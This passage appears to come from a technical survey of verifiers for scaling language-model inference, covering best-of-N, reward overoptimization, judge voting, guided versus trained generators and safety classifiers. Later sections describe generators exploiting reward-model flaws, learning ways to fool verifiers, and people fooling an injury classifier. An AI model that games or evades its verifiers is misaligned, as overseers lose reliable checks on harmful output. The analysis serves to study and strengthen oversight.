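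The ceiling on hard tasks is much lower than one calculated from the average success rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. For a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling with the verifier in the table is below 1%.

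Majority voting uses no verifier, so false acceptances don't affect it, but it has a limit of its own. On the same benchmark, its accuracy levels off near 43%, although the attempts eventually include a correct answer to 98% of the problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that a vote settles on the generator's most common answer. If the generator gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

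### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring output instead of a random accepted one. With many samples, the winner almost always comes from the very top of the score range, so the share of correct outputs there determines the result. Suppose a verifier gives only three scores, and 100 typical outputs divide as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Share correct |
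|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Medium | 25 | 15 | 63% |
| Low | 4 | 50 | 7% |

The verifier is useful overall, since a medium score is good evidence of a correct output. But a few wrong outputs have some feature that it overrates. Let $R_b$ be the probability that an output scores at level $b$ or below, and $c_b$ the share of correct outputs at that level. Iyengar shows that best-of-N, with ties broken at random, succeeds with probability

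$$\sum_b\big(R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N\big)\,c_b.$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the best of the N scores lies at level $b$. In this example, the success rate rises from 30% with one sample to 48% with four, then falls to 34% with 16 and 18% with 64. If the output were instead chosen at random from all those with a medium or high score, the success rate would approach 57% as N grows.

In practice, the highest-scoring answer is more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. Iyengar reports that on MATH-500, the answer ranked highest by a combined score from many weak verifiers was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer ranked highest by the same score was correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge.

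Cobbe and colleagues had seen accuracy fall beyond about 400 candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of decline systematically. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they defined true quality as the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of outputs ranked by the larger model, and used these smaller models as verifiers for best-of-N.

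The true score first rose with N and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, which they computed as $\log N-(N-1)/N$. The gain in true score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the verifier. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and disappears at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows very slowly with N, the decline can take a long time. If the best N is 32, the gain disappears only at about 60,000 samples.

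Random noise in the scores does not necessarily make true quality decline as N grows. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any increase in the winning score then comes from higher true quality, so true quality keeps rising with N. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they saw needs another explanation, such as noise with more extreme values or outputs that exploit a flaw in the verifier.

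More training data for the verifier helps. In their experiments, verifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and above that, more data raised the true score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law that includes the amount of preference data. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

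### A more cautious use of the scores

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove how much harm a large N can do. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the verifier's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, with rewards between 0 and 1. Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely as the generator does, so the verifier's mean squared error on the outputs Best-of-N returns can be up to $N\varepsilon^2$.

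They compare best-of-N with a better distribution over outputs, such as one that produces only correct answers. Let $C$ be the factor by which this distribution exceeds the generator's probability, averaged over its own outputs. Once N is somewhat larger than $C$, best-of-N falls short of its average reward by at most about

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls as good outputs become more likely to appear among the samples, while the second grows as the program selects more strongly for the verifier's errors. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 the second term is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct tasks on which best-of-N really does lose about $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof.

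Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output $x$ with score $s(x)$ the weight

$$w(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The developer sets $\beta$, and the program chooses $\lambda$ so that the average weight over the samples is 1. It then uses rejection sampling to draw an output with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose four outputs have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the cutoff $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the program picks the highest-scoring output 75% of the time. With $\beta=0.3$, it picks that output only half the time.

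The parameter $\beta$ therefore limits the effect of high scores, because no output can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the generator, whatever N is. For a well-chosen $\beta$, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, or 0.03 in the example, and this bound does not grow with N. In general, no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. But the right $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers rarely know, so they have to tune $\beta$.

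The practical benefit is clearest with a weak verifier. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 solutions to each school mathematics problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unguided generator, while the cautious method changed it by +0.9%, with an equally large margin of error. With three larger reward models, both methods improved accuracy, and neither was consistently better. The comparison gives the cautious method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

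### How the error curve sets accuracy

When every output is either right or wrong, we can determine exactly when more samples do harm. A threshold turns the verifier's scores into decisions to accept or reject. Each threshold gives a true acceptance rate and a false acceptance rate, and plotting the first against the second for all thresholds gives the verifier's ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the accuracy of best-of-N on a given task depends only on this curve and the generator's success rate $p$. The same holds for a program that samples until an output passes a threshold.

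With ever more samples, only the strictest thresholds matter. Let $m$ be the slope of the curve at its starting point, which is the ratio of true to false acceptances among the highest scores. If the curve starts at zero, the accuracy of both methods approaches

$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p+1-p}.$$

This is the precision ceiling with $m$ in place of $\tau/f$. For a generator that is right 5% of the time, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 32%, and a slope of 100 gives 84%. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

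Accuracy never falls as N grows if the curve becomes steadily flatter from left to right. In the example with three scores, the curve gets steeper instead, from a slope of 0.5 for high scores to 3.9 for medium ones, so more samples eventually lower accuracy.

Results with few samples are a poor guide to this limit, because they depend mostly on lenient thresholds, at the other end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B solve school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples, but the results diverged as the number of samples grew. A developer who tests with four samples therefore cannot tell which verifier will be better with 100.

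If the curve flattens in this way, sampling until an output passes a threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Any advantage disappears as the number of samples grows. Best-of-N is easier to use because the number of samples is fixed in advance and they can be generated in parallel.

A strict threshold is also worthwhile only with enough attempts. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software issues. With one attempt per issue, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches.

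### Judges that make the same mistakes

A majority vote among several judges can reduce false acceptances only if the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges each accepted 10% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would accept fewer than one wrong output in 1,000. The ceiling for the generator that is right 5% of the time would rise from 32% to 98%. But if every judge accepts the same 10% of wrong outputs, the majority vote accepts them too.

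Real judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language models on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had written. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, so if their mistakes had been independent, six or more judges would have accepted only about 15% of them.

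More judges can even lower precision. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the probabilities that a majority of $k$ calls accepts a correct and a wrong output. The precision ceiling with $k$ calls is lower than with one call exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

A majority vote makes the more common verdict on each output more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose 60% of wrong outputs each have a 75% chance of fooling a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong outputs, but a vote over very many judges accepts 60%, because it passes every output that fools most judges. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct outputs, the vote accepts that 90% too. For a generator that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

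In the MATH-500 data, Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. The majority vote accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7% with one call, and 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed and the measured success rate moved by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls mostly wasted computation.

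On GPQA, nine judge calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. With 64 samples per question, they raised the success rate by 4.8 points. A developer therefore has to measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap on the task at hand.

### Accuracy pooled over tasks

A standard measure of a verifier is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Researchers often compute it over outputs pooled across all tasks, but a program that chooses an output compares only outputs for the same task.

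A verifier's AUC can be much higher over all tasks together than within each task. Suppose a verifier scores every output for an easy task 0.8 and every output for a hard task 0.2, and the generator is right nine times out of ten on the easy task and once in ten on the hard one. The AUC over both tasks together is 0.90, because most correct outputs belong to the easy task. Within each task it is 0.5, so the scores cannot help choose between outputs for the same task.

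On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar measured a verifier AUC of 0.79 across all patches and 0.75 when comparing only patches for the same issue. The verifier's average score for an issue was correlated with how often the generator solved it (r = 0.59), so part of the pooled AUC came from recognising easy issues. A forecast based on pooled scores overestimated the success rate of choosing the best of 16 patches by 5.3 points. Adjusting for each issue's average score reduced the error to 2.4 points.

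Pooling acceptance rates across tasks causes a similar error in forecasts for judges. On GPQA with 64 samples, the predicted gain from nine calls was 10.0 points, about twice the actual gain. Iyengar instead averaged the success formula over individual tasks, using 32 labelled samples per task in a small pilot. This predicted a gain of 4.6 points on tasks outside the pilot, where the actual gain was 4.8.

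### Imperfect unit tests

Even tests that run the finished code accept wrong programs if the tests cover too few cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied HumanEval and MBPP, two programming benchmarks that have extended versions with many more tests. It used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was correct.

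Among solutions that passed the original tests, weaker generators had a higher share of wrong ones. For some weak generators, a solution that passed was still less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt, so even unlimited resampling could never bring them up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized returning faulty code. A correct program earned 1 point, a faulty one that passed the tests lost $c$ points, and returning nothing scored 0. Under this scoring, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above $c/(1+c)$. At $c=1$ the threshold is 50%. With the verifier in the first table, accepted outputs meet it when the generator is right 30% of the time but not when it is right 5% of the time. At $c=4$ the threshold is 80%, just above the stronger generator's ceiling.

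Easy tasks usually produce an accepted program within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where the ceiling on accuracy is low. In the experiments, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten, even though computation was treated as free. When the generator was weak and errors were heavily penalized, the best choice could be to make no attempts at all.

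Iyengar confirmed on the same data that false acceptances depend strongly on the generator, but measured a different quantity, the share of *wrong* programs that pass. This share rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. The two findings are compatible because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to detect but also rarer. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, and the tests accepted all correct programs, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

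Iyengar also found that verifiers with adjustable thresholds can avoid this rise. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would give. The fixed threshold had let through more of the stronger model's wrong answers because all of its answers, right or wrong, tended to score higher. Fixed tests have no threshold to adjust, so a developer who changes the generator has to measure the tests' error rates again.

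Guidance during writing can raise the highest accuracy that repeated sampling can reach, because a larger share of the outputs to be checked are correct. But it favours outputs that the verifier overrates, so if the same verifier also decides which outputs to accept, it will probably accept a larger share of the wrong ones.

A final check that makes different mistakes from the verifier should therefore help more than running the verifier again. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) has a small language model write code to check the calculations in each solution, discards solutions that fail, and ranks the rest with a reward model. With this filter and repeated sampling, Llama-3.2 1B outperformed Llama-3.1 8B on the MATH benchmark.

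## Guiding a frozen generator compared with training it

Guidance requires extra computation for every answer because the generator never improves. A developer who controls the weights can instead use the rewards to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes many outputs, a program or a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

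### The shared target

The usual objective for this training is the KL-penalised reward $J$ described earlier. The distribution that maximises $J$ is $P^*_\beta$, the generator's distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* explains that training searches for weights whose output distribution is as close as possible to this target. Rohatgi and colleagues use the same target for guided sampling. For any distribution π, $J$ is below its maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P^*_\beta)$, whether π comes from new weights or from a program that guides the original model. The two approaches differ in when they use computation and where errors arise.

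Training uses most of its computation before the model receives a prompt. If training stops too early, or the new weights work badly on an unfamiliar prompt, sampling for longer does not bring the outputs closer to the target. Guidance uses its computation while generating each answer, and its errors come from inaccurate verifier scores and too few samples. If the final rewards are exact, backtracking or resampling can correct for wrong scores on prefixes, given enough computation.

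The training objective also penalizes lost variety only slightly. Suppose the target splits its probability evenly between two correct proofs, but the trained generator always writes the first. The KL divergence is then log 2, so the shortfall is 0.69β. With β = 0.001, the shortfall from never writing the second proof is only 0.0007 points of reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that coefficient for the reasoning model R1 and the earlier R1-Zero. Their training method, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model in the penalty with the current model. If each 400-step stage reached its optimum, $k$ stages would reweight the original generator by $\exp(kr/\beta)$, as a single stage with penalty coefficient $\beta/k$ would. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps make 26 stages.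 This is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, but the penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that common training algorithms only approximate the penalised objective.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose training the generator costs $T$ and training a verifier costs $T_v$. Each answer then costs $c$ from the trained generator and $g$ from the guided one. If both are equally accurate, training becomes cheaper after

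$$n=\frac{T-T_v}{g-c}$$

answers.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for both approaches with the same generator, Qwen-2.5-3B. The generator acted as an agent carrying out school science experiments in a text simulator. One version was trained with GRPO, while the other stayed frozen and was guided by a trained verifier using sequential Monte Carlo.

| Generator | Attempts per task | Score | Training cost | Cost of one test run |
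|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 0.182 | $395 | $5 |
| Trained | 20 | 0.187 | $395 | $50 |
| Frozen and guided | 5 | 0.133 | $148 | $47 |
| Frozen and guided | 20 | 0.216 | $148 | $211 |

Guidance with 20 attempts and the trained generator with one attempt break even at (395 − 148)/(211 − 5), or about 1.2, test runs. Guidance therefore takes less total compute for one test run and more for two or more, though it also scores higher. When there were several attempts, the best was chosen using the simulator's true reward, which many real tasks don't have. Even with this selection, making 20 attempts barely improved the trained generator's score, which suggests that its attempts had become very similar.

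The break-even point can come much later for a large reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a training cost of $294,000, excluding the pretraining of the base model. On competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens on average, while GPT-4o, a model without such training, wrote 711. Suppose a verifier costs $30,000 to train and almost nothing to run, and tokens cost $1 per million. If the frozen generator needs 64 solutions of 700 tokens to match one R1 answer of 8,800 tokens, guidance costs 3.6 cents more per answer, and training pays for itself after about 7.3 million answers. If 16 solutions are enough, training pays for itself after 110 million answers. With 12 or fewer, guidance is always cheaper.

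This calculation's weak point is that it assumes equal accuracy. R1 solved 61.8% of those competition problems, compared with 24.7% for GPT-4o. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved on a single GPT-4o answer. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 reached 79.8% with a single answer. These votes used no verifier, and the two models differ in more than their training, so the results do not show that guidance would fail. But a frozen generator may need far more than 64 solutions to match a trained model's accuracy, if it can match it at all.

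### Why DeepSeek dropped process verifiers and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, general reasoning has no clear division into small steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a generator trained on a reward model's scores will eventually exploit the reward model's flaws, and retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates the process.

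DeepSeek saw such exploitation with a different reward model, which scored helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the generator's results on Codeforces programming contests got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

Tree search failed for other reasons. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, and the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model to guide every step, and an accurate one was hard to train. DeepSeek had hoped to improve the generator and the value model in turn, as AlphaGo had done in Go, but could not reproduce that success with text.

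Most of this is an argument against using process verifiers to *train* a generator. DeepSeek acknowledges that a process reward model can help to rank finished answers or guide a search, and that tree search can improve answers when it uses a value model trained beforehand. A verifier that estimates value also avoids some of the difficulties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues scored blocks of tokens without defining steps, and they only had to check the final answer to produce their labels.

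The results of training without a process verifier are a more serious challenge to guidance. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% using only simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. During training, words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, as the model learned to check and revise its work. Training makes such behaviour more common, so later rounds start from better proposals. With a frozen generator, a verifier can select this behaviour only after the generator produces it by chance, and the search must be repeated for every question, although a process verifier can make it easier by rewarding partial progress.

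For a smaller model, fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs may work better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6%.

### Recent gains with frozen generators

Guidance has nevertheless improved frozen generators in several recent tests. Hwang and colleagues compared one attempt, the best of 15 and 15 guided attempts on three agent tasks. Here are four of their results:

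| Task and generator | One attempt | Best of 15 | Guided, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| Science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Crafting in a game, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| Crafting in a game, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In the first two rows, most of the improvement comes from making 15 attempts and choosing among them by the true reward, and guidance adds about 0.06. Guidance helps much more in the third row and hurts in the fourth. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at crafting that its attempts gave the verifier little variety to learn from, so the program discarded some promising attempts. The verifier ran only once or twice per attempt, so the methods in the last two columns used nearly the same amount of computation.

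Training the verifier was essential. When Hwang and colleagues prompted a language model to estimate the value instead, guidance beat best-of-15 in only four of nine comparisons, with one tie. However, they trained the verifier on only the best of several attempts at each task, so its scores probably overestimate the average reward. This may not matter for finding one good attempt, but it means the program does not sample accurately from the target distribution.

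Guidance can also make a frozen model behave somewhat more like a trained one. Wang, Chen and colleagues developed a guidance method that rewrites finished responses. Across five pretrained models, it raised the average similarity in behaviour between each model and its instruction-tuned version from 0.256 to 0.385.

None of these generators reasoned at length, since Hwang and colleagues switched off the OpenAI models' built-in reasoning. *PRISM* tests gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had already trained to reason. The model writes ten solutions and revises them over five rounds, while a prompted copy of the same model scores the steps. The method uses these scores to choose which solutions to copy and which revisions to accept.

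| Method | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Cost of all three test sets |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 58.9% | $0.08 |
| One answer from the larger gpt-oss-120b | 77.8% | $0.20 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | 76.7% | $0.87 |
| Vote weighted by step scores | 77.8% | $1.01 |
| Repeatedly merging solutions, without step scores | 87.8% | $4.03 |
| Full method with step scores | 90.0% | $6.76 |

The full method gains a lot over majority voting but costs almost eight times as much, enough to pay for a vote over nearly 80 answers. Most of the gain seems to come from rewriting, since merging solutions without step scores did almost as well on AIME (2.2 points lower, which is less than one of its 30 problems) and slightly better on another competition. In the guided search by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, which also used reasoning models, the advantage over majority voting shrank to 1.4 points for the largest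 generator.

On AIME 2024, a majority vote raised R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, and 64 attempts included a correct answer 90.0% of the time. A perfect verifier choosing among those finished answers would therefore beat the vote by only 3.3 points. Guiding the model as it writes could add more, but only by leading it to solutions it did not find in 64 attempts.

None of these studies compares trained and frozen versions of the same generator at equal total computation. The experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B comes closest. With 20 attempts each, and including training, the first test run cost $358 with guidance and $445 with the trained generator. Excluding training, however, the guided run cost four times as much as the trained one, so guidance would become more expensive overall after enough runs. DeepSeek controlled for the number of tokens, but it compared different models and used no verifier.

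### What a frozen generator offers an overseer

When the verifier is there to prevent harm, how easily its faults can be corrected matters as well as cost and accuracy. A generator trained on a verifier's scores may learn a general way of fooling the verifier, use it on new prompts, and keep using it after someone corrects the verifier. A frozen generator is not trained on the scores, and replacing a faulty verifier takes effect with the next answer.

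Selection also favours the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the generator writes a certain harmful output once in 100,000 attempts, and the verifier wrongly scores it one point above everything else. Best-of-100 makes an output at most 100 times as likely, so it returns this one at most once in 1,000 answers. Training to the optimum with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so the generator would write the harmful output 18% of the time. Guided sampling that reached the same target distribution would return it just as often. Freezing the weights therefore does not limit the damage unless the developer also limits how strongly the program selects. Choosing the best of four candidates for each of 16 blocks is too loose a limit to be useful, because it could in principle make an output 4^16 times as likely.

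Developers can also bring back the training signal by using selected outputs to train the next generator, as Uesato and colleagues did.

### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of a safety filter. A language model continued three-sentence story excerpts by one sentence, and a separate classifier with 304 million parameters was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The program drew new continuations only until one passed, so the selection was mild. The classifier scored complete sentences, which made it an outcome verifier for a very short output.

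Ziegler and colleagues set their final classifier to reject a sentence if it put the probability of an injury above 0.18%. In a test of 100,033 examples, it missed 2 of the 2,447 with injuries, or 0.08%. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.3%. About one in 37,000 of the examples that passed had an injury, compared with one in 41 before filtering.

The classifier also rejected 24.5% of the harmless examples, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories. People comparing filtered and unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. A story can continue in many harmless ways, so a false rejection usually means only that another sentence must be generated. In use, the classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of proposals, so each accepted sentence took roughly two to two and a half attempts. Ziegler and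 colleagues caution that such a strict threshold may not work as well for other kinds of text.

The strict threshold accounts for most of this reliability. Ziegler and colleagues also trained the classifier on examples that people had written to fool it, but a version without this training missed just as many injuries in the ordinary test. The extra training did help against deliberate attempts to fool the classifier, raising the average time people needed to find a new failure from 13 minutes to 26 when they used a tool that suggested wording changes. A program's search for high scores can also find such failures, so the classifier can miss far more injuries in that program's output than in ordinary text.

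### Classifiers that run while the model writes

AI companies now run safety classifiers on text while their models are writing it. Such a classifier is, broadly, a process verifier with a threshold. It scores the unfinished answer as it grows, and if the estimated risk is too high, the service stops the answer, replaces it with a refusal or passes it to a more thorough check.

A false alarm is worse here than in the story experiment, because the user may get no answer at all. A service could hardly refuse a quarter of all harmless requests. Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If a classifier checks each answer 20 times, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per check, it stops about 2% of harmless answers, assuming the checks are independent. The total should be lower in practice, because successive checks cover much of the same text.

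How much computation a verifier adds depends on its design. For example, a separate classifier with a tenth of the generator's parameters adds about 10% if it reads each token once, or less if a smaller classifier screens the answers first.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports results with and without the external risk control system in DeepSeek's own service, which uses a prompted language model as a reviewer. On questions chosen to provoke unsafe answers, the system reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. The share of safe answers that weren't refusals fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. If the model's underlying answers were similar in both tests, the system blocked at least one in 14 of these safe answers. The false-alarm rate should be much lower for everyday questions, since few of them resemble dangerous requests.
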